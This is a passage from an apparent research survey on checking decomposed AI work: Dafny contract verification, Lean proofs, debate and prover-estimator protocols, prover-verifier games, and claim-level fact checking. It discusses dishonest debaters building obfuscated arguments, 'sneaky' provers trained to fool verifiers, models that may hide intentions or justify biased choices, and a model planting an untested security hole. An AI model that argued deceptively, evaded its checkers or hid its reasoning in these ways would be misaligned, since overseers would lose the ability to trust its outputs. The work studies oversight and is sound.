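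AI models could do more of the reading, but they aren't yet reliable at it. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in long agent runs. The best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of command-line runs. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on runs with labelled mistakes did better than all six. When it chose the best of several complete attempts at the command-line tasks, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, but this required running the agent several times on each task.

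## When every piece passes its check and the whole still fails

Checking a task one step at a time works only if correct steps produce a correct whole. In Towers of Hanoi they do, because each call passes on the positions of all the disks, which is all the next call needs. In most other work, a piece can pass its own check and still not fit the piece that uses it.

Suppose an airline owes compensation to passengers who land at least three hours late, and a program decides who qualifies with two functions. The first takes the scheduled and actual landing times and returns the delay in minutes. The second takes a delay and returns "yes" if it is 3 or more, because its author had hours in mind. Together they pay passengers who land only three minutes late. Each function does what its description requires, so testing or reviewing each one against its description will find no bug. Having copies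 of a model vote on each step would not help either, because they would all agree on each function's output.

### What has to match where two pieces meet

A specification sets out what a piece of work needs and what it guarantees. For a function in a program, the formal version is called a contract. It has a precondition, P, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, Q, which the output will satisfy. If the first function turns *x* into *y* and the second turns *y* into *z*, checking both functions amounts to checking the whole program only if two more statements are true:

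**Q₁(x, y) implies P₂(y)**

**Q₁(x, y) and Q₂(y, z) together imply Goal(x, z)**

The first condition is that the first function guarantees everything the second one needs. The second condition is that the two guarantees together give what the user wanted from the whole program. The airline program meets the first condition, since any non-negative number is a valid delay. It fails the second because a delay of 45 minutes produces a "yes" when the passenger is owed nothing. To catch this, someone has to write down the goal for the whole program and check the combined functions against it.

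Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that every function meets its contract on all valid inputs. When one function calls another, the verifier uses only the called function's contract and ignores its code, much as Parnas's modules hid their design decisions from each other. A person checking the program can also read contracts instead of code, but only if the contracts specify enough.

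### Writing contracts for several functions at once

Language models have done poorly at this. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced DafnyCOMP, a set of 400 programs with two to five functions each. In 300 of the programs, each function passes its output to the next, and the other 100 have branching structures. The model writes the contracts, and Dafny then tries to verify the whole program.

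On earlier benchmarks that tested one function at a time, models wrote well-formed Dafny more than 99% of the time, and more than 58% of their programs passed verification. On DafnyCOMP's chains, the best model got 2% of programs verified with eight attempts at each, and most models got less than 1%. Branching programs were about as difficult, and extra attempts did not solve the problem.

The 2025 preprint describes the failures in more detail, though its scores are out of date (its best model reached 7%). Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on programs that Dafny had already verified with other contracts, so a solution always existed. They sorted 900 failures by cause.

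| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| A contract leaves out something another function needs | 39.2% |
| The contract or proof contradicts the code | 21.7% |
| An argument about a loop or recursion breaks down partway | 14.1% |
| Other, such as syntax errors and timeouts | 25.0% |

In an example of the most common failure, a function correctly adds up the digits of a number, but its contract doesn't guarantee that the result is never negative. The function passes verification by itself. The next function accepts only non-negative input, and Dafny can't prove that the sum meets this requirement. A reader can see from the code that the sum is never negative, but Dafny relies only on the contract, so one missing line makes the whole program fail.

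The drop from 58% to 2% overstates the difficulty of combining functions. If a model had an independent 58% chance of verifying each of three functions, it would verify all three only about 20% of the time. Most of the remaining gap could come from harder functions. The researchers chose functions with complicated control flow, and the median program needed seven loop invariants (conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop), compared with an average of two in DafnyBench, one of the older benchmarks. DafnyBench also gives models the contracts and asks them only to restore missing proof hints. A cleaner test would give models the same functions one at a time and ask for the same contracts.

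Models have also improved since then. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score on DafnyBench rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for a single newer model, and the system in *AxDafny* (2026) reached 92.7%. The 2% on DafnyCOMP may be just as outdated, but better scores on single functions don't guarantee that models have learned to make contracts fit together.

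### Programs verified against almost nothing

The failures in DafnyCOMP are visible because the verifier rejects the program. Weak contracts can also lead the verifier to accept a program that does the wrong thing, because leaving out a guarantee that nothing else in the program depends on makes verification easier.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a method in which a model writes a Dafny program and a compiler translates it into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately written specification. For most of them, Dafny had shown that the program would finish without errors such as reading past the end of a list, but not that it would return the right answer.

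The cause may be the prompt, whose example program has no postcondition, rather than an inability to write one. Most of the programs were also correct, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests. But the evidence for that came from the tests, not from verification, and the word "verified" would have misled anyone who took it to mean the answers were right.

The same researchers built a system that rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. Even when every component passed, 11.5% of programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks (124 of 1,080) and 14.8% on another (229 of 1,545). Some of these failures may come from the translation to Rust or from faulty tests. Others probably come from specifications that allow too much. For example, the specification for a function that should return the largest number in a list might require only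 that the result is not negative, so the function could return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass verification.

This requirement also left many tasks without a fully verified program. Only 52% of attempts on the first set and 22% on the second produced one. A developer who needed an answer to every task would have to accept unverified code for the rest.

#### Testing the contract itself

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, found a way to test whether a contract is too weak. They call a contract strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. Their tool looks for proof of one or the other:

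1. To show that a contract is strong, the tool writes a small program that calls the function twice on the same input, and asks Dafny to prove that the two outputs are equal. Because Dafny sees only the contract, it can succeed only if the contract fixes the output.
2. To show that a contract is weak, the tool makes small changes to the code until it finds a different version that still verifies. It then looks for an input on which the two versions return different results.

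A person can rerun either piece of evidence without trusting the tool that found it. Silva and colleagues did this for 3,910 verified functions from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 of the contracts (85%) were weak. One of these, which the benchmark had labelled strong, is for a function that calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The contract guarantees only that the answer is not negative, so a version that always returns 0 also verifies. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original function returns 462.

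The problem also occurs in working systems. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier study of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. IronFleet's specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once, so the system still passed verification after the study's researchers switched off the code that discards duplicate requests.

A weak contract can be appropriate when a function may return several right answers. If a function finds any free seat on a flight, a contract that allowed only one seat would be needlessly strict. A strong contract can also be the wrong one. Both functions in the airline program could have strong contracts, because each returns exactly one correct result for every input, and the program would still pay the wrong passengers. Silva and colleagues' test shows whether a contract determines what one piece does, but someone still has to check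 that the pieces produce the right result together.

### Why lemmas combine without loss

Formal mathematics avoids most of these problems. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a proof in a precise language, and a small program checks every inference. Long proofs rely on intermediate results called lemmas. The rest of the proof uses only a lemma's statement, so nothing in the lemma's own proof can affect the theorem, however long or strange that proof is.

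For example, to prove that there is always a prime number larger than *n*, a prover could divide the work like this:

- **Lemma 1:** every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor.
- **Lemma 2:** no prime up to *n* divides *n*! + 1, where *n*! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*.
- **Final step:** by Lemma 1, *n*! + 1 has a prime factor, and by Lemma 2 that factor must be larger than *n*.

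Three models could do these parts separately, each seeing only the statements it needs. If the checker accepts all three, the theorem is proved. The joins need no separate check, because the final step proves that the lemmas imply the theorem.

A bad division can't lead to a wrong theorem either, though it can waste effort. If Lemma 1 covered every whole number, it would be false, because 1 has no prime factor, so nobody could prove it. If Lemma 2 covered only primes smaller than *n*, it would be true but too weak, and the checker would reject the final step because the factor might be *n* itself.

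Splitting can even save computation here. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of proving each of the three parts in one attempt. It would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get all three right in a single proof, but only about 30 if the checker accepted each part separately. This is the same saving as in Simon's example of the safe whose dials click one by one. It depends on a good plan, though, because attempts to prove a false lemma never succeed, and they look just like failed attempts to prove a true but very difficult one. The prover has to decide when to stop and choose different lemmas, and the work on the old ones may be wasted.

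#### When the formal statement is not what anyone meant

Even with a perfect proof, the theorem may not express what its author wanted. No checker can settle this, because the original request is in ordinary language. The risk grows when the same AI system interprets the request and does the work, since one misreading can affect both.

In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) measured how often this happens with Claude models and four hardware designs. The models translated written requirements into formal properties, and a standard verifier checked the designs against them. All 98 translations were well formed, but only 44 (45%) matched the intended meaning. The rest differed in details such as timing windows. When these translations were accepted as written, the verifier certified 56 of 244 violations (23%) as correct on designs that broke some of the requirements.

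Shashank's remedy is to have two models translate each requirement without seeing the design or each other's work, and then have software compare the translations. Where they differ, the software finds an example that one translation allows and the other forbids, and a person decides which translation is right. The next table shows how many requirements each rule accepts without human review. The first number is for reference designs, where most requirements should pass, and the second is for faulty designs, where no violated requirement should pass.

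| Rule for accepting a requirement | Accepted on reference designs (of 104) | Violations accepted on faulty designs (of 244) |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier proves one model's translation | 92 | 56 |
| The verifier proves both translations | 77 | 10 |
| The translations also agree, given all the other requirements | 31 | 0 |
| The translations agree even without the other requirements | 7 | 0 |

Preventing false certificates therefore requires a lot of human review. Under the third rule, a person would have to look at 73 of the 104 cases, most of which the verifier had already proved. All the improvement over the fourth rule came from one of the four designs. The review may still take less work than reading the designs, because the person judges only a short example of the design's behaviour.

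Checking that the translations agreed didn't catch every violation. On ten programming tasks, the same approach wrongly certified 3 of 33, because both translators and all three models that wrote the code had interpreted an ambiguous phrase in the same way. Shared errors like this also limit voting among copies of a model.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Most important questions have no formal statement. For these, AI safety researchers have proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. In the recursive version, a debater supports an answer by dividing it into smaller claims, the opponent picks the one that looks wrong, and the debater divides that claim again. After several rounds, the claim is small enough for the judge to check. The judge reads only one path through a very large argument. This works if the opponent can find the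 path that leads to the mistake.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of this idea with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that was certainly wrong but in which neither side could find the error, which they called an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published number that is very hard to factor. A standard test can quickly show that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater argues that it has none by claiming that there is no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but would have to factor RSA-2048 to say reliably which. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the ranges, almost every small claim the judge might check will be true.

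Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular argument to fool a judge, because it looks so different from an honest one. The physics questions in their experiments were more worrying. They believed that for every question they had studied, a dishonest debater could build an argument that a judge could not distinguish from an honest one. The debater repeatedly chooses a reasonable-sounding subclaim that supports the answer, would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. A debater with a wrong answer ends up with several false claims to build on, without knowing which ones they are.

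#### Why honest arguments look the same

An honest argument can be just as long, and it may also depend on every step being right. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two example honest arguments, and each already had about 30 claims. If a judge were 99% sure of each of 60 independent claims, the chance that all of them were true would be only 55%. The dishonest side can therefore plausibly say that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

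Random checks don't solve this, because a sample of a few steps will rarely include the only bad one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They thought many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. An expert can be rightly confident in an answer because of long experience, but unable to give reasons that a layperson could check one by one.

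This lowers performance even if no AI system is ever dishonest. A developer who accepts only answers with short, checkable arguments has to give up some correct answers that the model reaches in other ways.

### Putting probabilities on the pieces

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by changing what the opponent has to do. The opponent no longer needs to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The debate proceeds as follows:

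1. The first system, the prover, answers the question, and the second system, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover divides its argument into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for these as well.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and states whether it is too high or too low.
4. The prover divides that subclaim, and the process repeats until a human judges the last claim.

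The prover earns points when it correctly identifies the direction of an error in the estimator's probabilities, and the number of points depends on the size of the error. The estimator loses the same number of points.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, because it can't identify a bad estimate either.

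Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can guarantee itself a positive average score against any estimator, if its argument meets the conditions below. They also prove that, against any prover, honest or not, some estimator can hold the prover's average score close to a limit proportional to how often its answers are right, using a bounded number of calls to the prover's own abilities. Developers could then judge from the average score whether training had produced a prover that usually answers correctly.

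#### What the guarantee assumes

The main condition is stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if raising the chance of error in each subclaim to at most *ε* raises the chance of error in the conclusion to at most *ρε*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds did, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the claim failed, so the argument is stable with *ρ* = 4, however many studies there are.

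A chain of reasoning is less stable. If a conclusion needs all *q* subclaims to be true and each has a small chance of error, the conclusion's chance of error can be *q* times as large, so *ρ* equals *q*. The protocol saves much work compared with checking the whole argument only if *ρ* is much smaller than *q*. It therefore helps least with the long arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, in which one mistake invalidates the conclusion.

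If the prover can find only unstable arguments, the estimator can defeat it even when the answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe way to fail, since the protocol can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one. In their example of an AI system that writes code, the prover would have to supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if a few of the tests provide little evidence. A developer who accepted the code without them would avoid that extra work.

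There are several more conditions:

- The prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its own argument, not just the original question.
- Each claim can have only a few subclaims, because the estimator's work grows in proportion to 8 to the power *q*, multiplied by *q*. Dividing claims into five parts instead of two multiplies this factor by 1,280.
- The human judgement at the end must be reliable.
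- Training must actually find the strategies that the proof shows to exist.

The honest prover's guaranteed score also shrinks with every round, to 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ after *d* rounds of division. With *ρ* = 4 and five rounds, it is only 1/4,096, so the estimator has to be extremely accurate to tell honest provers from dishonest ones.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such a system. The prover and estimator were both copies of a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and they debated answers to questions about long passages. Larger models judged the final claims. Training did not produce truthful reasoning, and the systems settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or on debates that revealed nothing. Guan and Hou argue that model size is not the only problem, but an experiment with one tiny model can't show that. Even without training, the estimator sometimes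 failed to give a valid probability.

An earlier version of the main theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability, which the current version corrects. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for dividing up questions. Barnes was more interested in experiments that would make debate work in practice.

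Some plans for showing that an AI system is safe already depend on a solution. The safety argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) depends on a debate protocol in which a system can't win with a false argument that neither side can refute. If the new protocol's conditions hold only for some questions, the safety argument would cover only those questions. For the others, developers would have to either reject correct answers that lack a stable argument or accept some answers they can't check.

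## Solving the task whole and splitting only the explanation

A developer can avoid most of the losses described so far by not splitting the work. One model solves the task with all the relevant material in its context, and a later step splits only the explanation into pieces that a weaker model or a person can check. The model doesn't work from summaries, which could leave out facts it needs. A badly split explanation can still mislead the checker, but it can't make the answer worse. But it is hard to get a capable model to write explanations that a weaker checker can judge. The first method of training a language model to do this lowered accuracy more than splitting the work had.

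### Training a model against its checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They call a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any error.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers made it more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible even when the final answer was right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. They did worst on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

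To prevent this, the researchers trained the models in a prover-verifier game. The prover is a large model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller model that estimates whether a solution is correct. Each round of the game has three parts:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
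2. The prover, instructed to be helpful, earns rewards for solutions that are correct and that convince the verifier.
3. The same prover, instructed to be "sneaky", earns rewards for solutions that are wrong and that convince the verifier.

The verifier's training examples for the next round then include the sneaky prover's most convincing wrong solutions. All the models restart from their original state each round, so only the examples change. The game has two goals, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. Researchers can only test soundness against the attacks they try.

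Over the rounds of training, the sneaky prover took longer to learn to produce convincing wrong solutions, and its mistakes became subtler. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The helpful prover was not trained on human judgements of legibility, so what made its solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check.

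The method worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two were the same size, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

#### The legibility tax

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the prover from this game was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this kind of loss a legibility tax. This 20-point loss is about five times the loss from answering subquestions in separate contexts, although the models and questions were different.

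Kirchner and colleagues thought their measurement might be too pessimistic. The prover had to use the same text to find the answer and to explain it in a way that satisfied the verifier. The same model also played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, under different instructions, and its accuracy as the helpful prover fell towards the end of each round, possibly because of what it had learned as the sneaky one.

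### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues proposed letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable justification. Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then stopped training it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for the verifier. A sneaky translator also receives the correct answer so that it can argue for a different one.

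The honest translator receives a penalty whenever its final answer differs from the solver's. It gains by convincing the verifier when the solver was right and loses by doing so when the solver was wrong. Kim and Lee prove that in any equilibrium of this game, the translator keeps all the solver's answers, and the verifier accepts its correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one. The next table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

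| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain | 22.3% |

The translator changed the final answer on only about two of the 1,024 problems, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. But the system has to write a second response to every problem, which takes extra computation.

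The test was easy, though. The solver was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a small model from 2023, and the problems were school mathematics that current models rarely get wrong. A translator might do much worse at making a difficult argument readable. The 22.3% for the joint method is also probably too low, because it comes from Kim and Lee's own reproduction on this small model, which had to write its proof without reasoning first. They name this lack of prior reasoning as another possible main cause of the tax.

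Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people could check the translations. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but one of their examples shows how this can go wrong. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. After eight rounds of training, the honest translation states yesterday's number as 42, calculates today's as 126, and gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translation has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. Neither translation adds 42 to 126, the only step that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

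A reader can easily do that sum, but in a harder problem the missing step might be one the checker can't do. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly warns that reasoning can be coherent from line to line and still skip a step that only a strong model could fill in.

### Checking claims one at a time

In both games, the verifier read a whole explanation and gave it one score. Many fact-checking systems instead use a model to break a text into short claims, ideally with one fact in each, and search for evidence about each claim. A checker then decides, for each claim, whether the evidence supports it, and the system combines the verdicts.

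Splitting a sentence into claims can show a reader exactly what is wrong with it, as in an example from *MiniCheck* (2024). A model summarised a broadcast discussion by writing that airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control but that experts disagree. In the discussion, the expert accepted the point about weather and disputed only the one about labour. If the system splits the sentence into four claims, the checker can reject the claim that experts disagree about weather and accept the other three.

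A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

#### What a sentence loses outside its paragraph

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) shows that a claim can be too small to check. In its example, a model writes a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that includes the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986." If "she" is replaced with "Ann Jansson" to make the claim self-contained, a search will find evidence that appears to confirm it, because a different Ann Jansson did win a medal there.

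One study tested 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. An automatic checker judged 68.7% of the bare claims correctly, and between 73.4% and 76.2% after a model had added context such as the person's profession. The checker caught 22% of the claims that the evidence did not support without added context, and at most 39% with it.

Too much context causes a different error. If the claim describes Jansson as "the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957", a reliable article that leaves out the birth date no longer fully supports it, and the checker may reject the claim even though its main point is true. Gunjal and Durrett estimate that adding context created a risk of such errors in 1.7% to 9.6% of claims, depending on the method. They recommend adding only enough to identify the subject, preferably a detail that most sources mention.

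Other claims depend on a neighbouring sentence. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compares two splitting methods on a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. The passage ends by naming the factors that the aircraft's success will depend on. One method produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which mentions neither the aircraft nor what the factor affects. The other method left out the whole sentence, so it would have gone unchecked.

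A text can also mislead when every claim in it is true and clear. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. Telling the same events in a different order suggests that Amy's outing with John provoked the violence. They made misleading versions of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes in this way, and tested whether checkers scored the accurate summaries higher.

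GPT-4o mini scored 64.2 when it judged each text as a whole and 50.5 when it checked separate facts, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Adding a check on the order of events gave scores more than eight points higher than the methods that check facts separately. Like the functions in the airline compensation program, the facts passed their own checks, and the error was in how they fitted together.

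#### When splitting makes the check more accurate

Splitting claims helps weak checkers and often harms strong ones. Hu and colleagues tested two checkers on 382 claims from Wikipedia, each about a sentence long. The table shows each checker's accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported claims so that guessing scores 50%.

| How the claim was checked | Average number of pieces | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
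|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1.0 | 54.8% | 80.0% |
| Split, keeping only verifiable claims | 2.6 | 52.2% | 74.7% |
| Split by a method designed for these claims | 3.1 | 56.3% | 76.8% |
| Split into the smallest facts | 3.9 | 56.9% | 71.1% |

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula:

**change in accuracy = A(pieces) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)**

Here A is the checker's accuracy on a text of a given complexity, *e* is the chance that one search returns misleading evidence, and *E* is the combined error from splitting the claim and running a search for every piece. In an invented example, *e* is 5% and *E* is 15%. When the system splits the claims, a weak checker that judges 60% of whole claims and 80% of pieces correctly improves from 57% to 68%. A strong checker that judges 85% of whole claims and 90% of pieces correctly drops from about 81% to 77%, because simpler claims improve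 its accuracy less while the extra errors are the same.

The formula also predicts that splitting should help more with longer texts. In a test with artificial combinations of up to nine claims, splitting helped up to a point, and the best number of pieces never exceeded the number of claims in the text. Some of the accuracy loss from splitting is avoidable. On one set of ChatGPT answers, splitting into the smallest facts lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%, but accuracy rose to 67.0% when a model reviewed the pieces for errors and rewrote them.

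Results for strong general models are similar. *MiniCheck* reports that splitting each claim changed GPT-4's average accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 75.3% to 75.6%, while roughly doubling the cost. For claims about numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) found a large gain from splitting, but *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found a loss with a model that reasoned about each claim several times. Some subquestions were about side issues and misled the model, and its repeated attempts already covered the different parts of the claim.

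*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) separates the evidence the checker sees for each piece from the verdicts it has on the pieces, which such comparisons often mix. Qwen3-14B judged whether rumours that spread on Twitter during breaking news were true. Its F1 score was 0.564 when it received the whole claim and all the evidence. The table gives its scores when it received the claim in pieces.

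| Verdicts on the pieces | Each piece with its own evidence | All the evidence repeated for each piece |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts from people | 0.627 | 0.587 |
| The model's own verdicts | 0.596 | 0.434 |
| No verdicts | 0.549 | 0.581 |

The best result, a gain of 0.06, required people to find the relevant sentences for each piece and decide whether the piece was true, which is most of the work of checking the claim. When the model judged the pieces itself and saw the same evidence for each, it scored 0.13 lower than when it judged the claim whole. On a larger collection of claims from many fields, splitting the claims lowered the score by 0.07 when the same evidence was repeated for each piece and the pieces had no verdicts. A wrong verdict on a piece did more harm than no verdict, so Akhter and colleagues recommend training checkers to answer "unverified" when they are unsure.

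Splitting text into claims has become fairly reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), people read 410 claims that a model had extracted from longer answers. Only one misstated its source, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which covers veterinary questions, found splitting flaws in 11 of 120 passages, but correcting them barely changed the final scores. Matching each claim with the right evidence is harder.

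A strong checker should therefore probably read each sentence whole, in the context of its paragraph, and split only the sentences that fail. Splitting then shows a reader which part is wrong without adding errors to the first check. If the checker wrongly accepts a sentence, that sentence is never split and its error is missed.

### Checking answers instead of processes

Solving the task whole gives up the control that Ought wanted over the process. Kirchner and colleagues say that a legible solution lets a reader check whether it is correct, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". Both prover-verifier games also need problems with known answers, because the verifier has to learn which solutions are right. Ought's example of a thirty-year policy has no known answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many kinds of problem with known answers would stay legible on problems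 without known answers, but they didn't test this.

When the prover's reward left out the known answers and depended only on convincing the verifier, the prover could learn to write convincing wrong solutions, and its accuracy could fall below 20%. Larger verifiers and verifiers trained on these failures were usually harder to fool. A small study with some design flaws found no clear improvement in how well people judged the later solutions.

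#### The stated reasons may not be the real ones

When separate calls do the work, each call's output is a step in producing the answer. A translator writes its explanation after the solver has answered, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. Kim and Lee call their translator faithful, but they mean only that its final answer matches the solver's, not that its explanation reflects how the solver reached it.

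If a model prefers a job candidate because of her gender, as GPT-3.5 seemed to in the nursing example, a translator could still justify the choice by her experience and qualifications. Every claim in that justification might be true and have a source, so a checker could verify them all without learning of the bias.

Using a separate translator also helps people who want to inspect the solver's reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues worry that training a model's reasoning to satisfy a checker could teach it to hide its intentions. If the checker judges only the translation, that pressure doesn't apply to the solver's own reasoning, and an investigator can still read it. But the solver is trained only to be correct, and such training made solutions hard for people to follow, so its reasoning may be honest but too difficult for the investigator to use.

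#### Actions that nobody can undo

An explanation that comes with the finished answer is also too late to prevent harm done during the task. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, but agents send messages, delete files and spend money while they work. In the simulated software company described earlier, a check on the final report would have come about 80 turns after the agent renamed an account.

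A developer can reduce this problem by having the agent work on a copy of the files, or draft its messages without sending them, and explain the result before anything takes effect. The agent keeps its full context, and the checker reviews only the few actions that can't be reversed. This works only if the developer knows in advance which actions those are. Some tasks also require the agent to act to learn what to do next. For example, an agent negotiating with a supplier can't draft the whole exchange before sending the first offer.

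#### When the answer is all that matters

Defenders of this approach can reply that for many tasks, nobody needs to know how the model found its answer. A formal proof is valid if the proof checker accepts it, even if the model found it by luck. A report's claim about a clinical trial is accurate if the trial's published results support it, and code is good enough if it behaves correctly. Kirchner and colleagues similarly write that in high-stakes settings "correctness is more important than understanding".

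The reply is strongest for proofs, because the checker examines every inference. It is weaker for code, because tests and contracts cover only what someone thought to include. A model could plant a security hole in behaviour that no test covers, so the reviewer would have some reason to care about its intentions. A report made of sourced claims can also mislead by leaving out a trial that found the opposite, and checking its claims will not reveal the omission.

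A hiring recommendation often has no correct answer to check it against. An employer who wants to rule out bias has to examine how the model decides, for instance by swapping the candidates' genders and running the model again, as in the nursing example.
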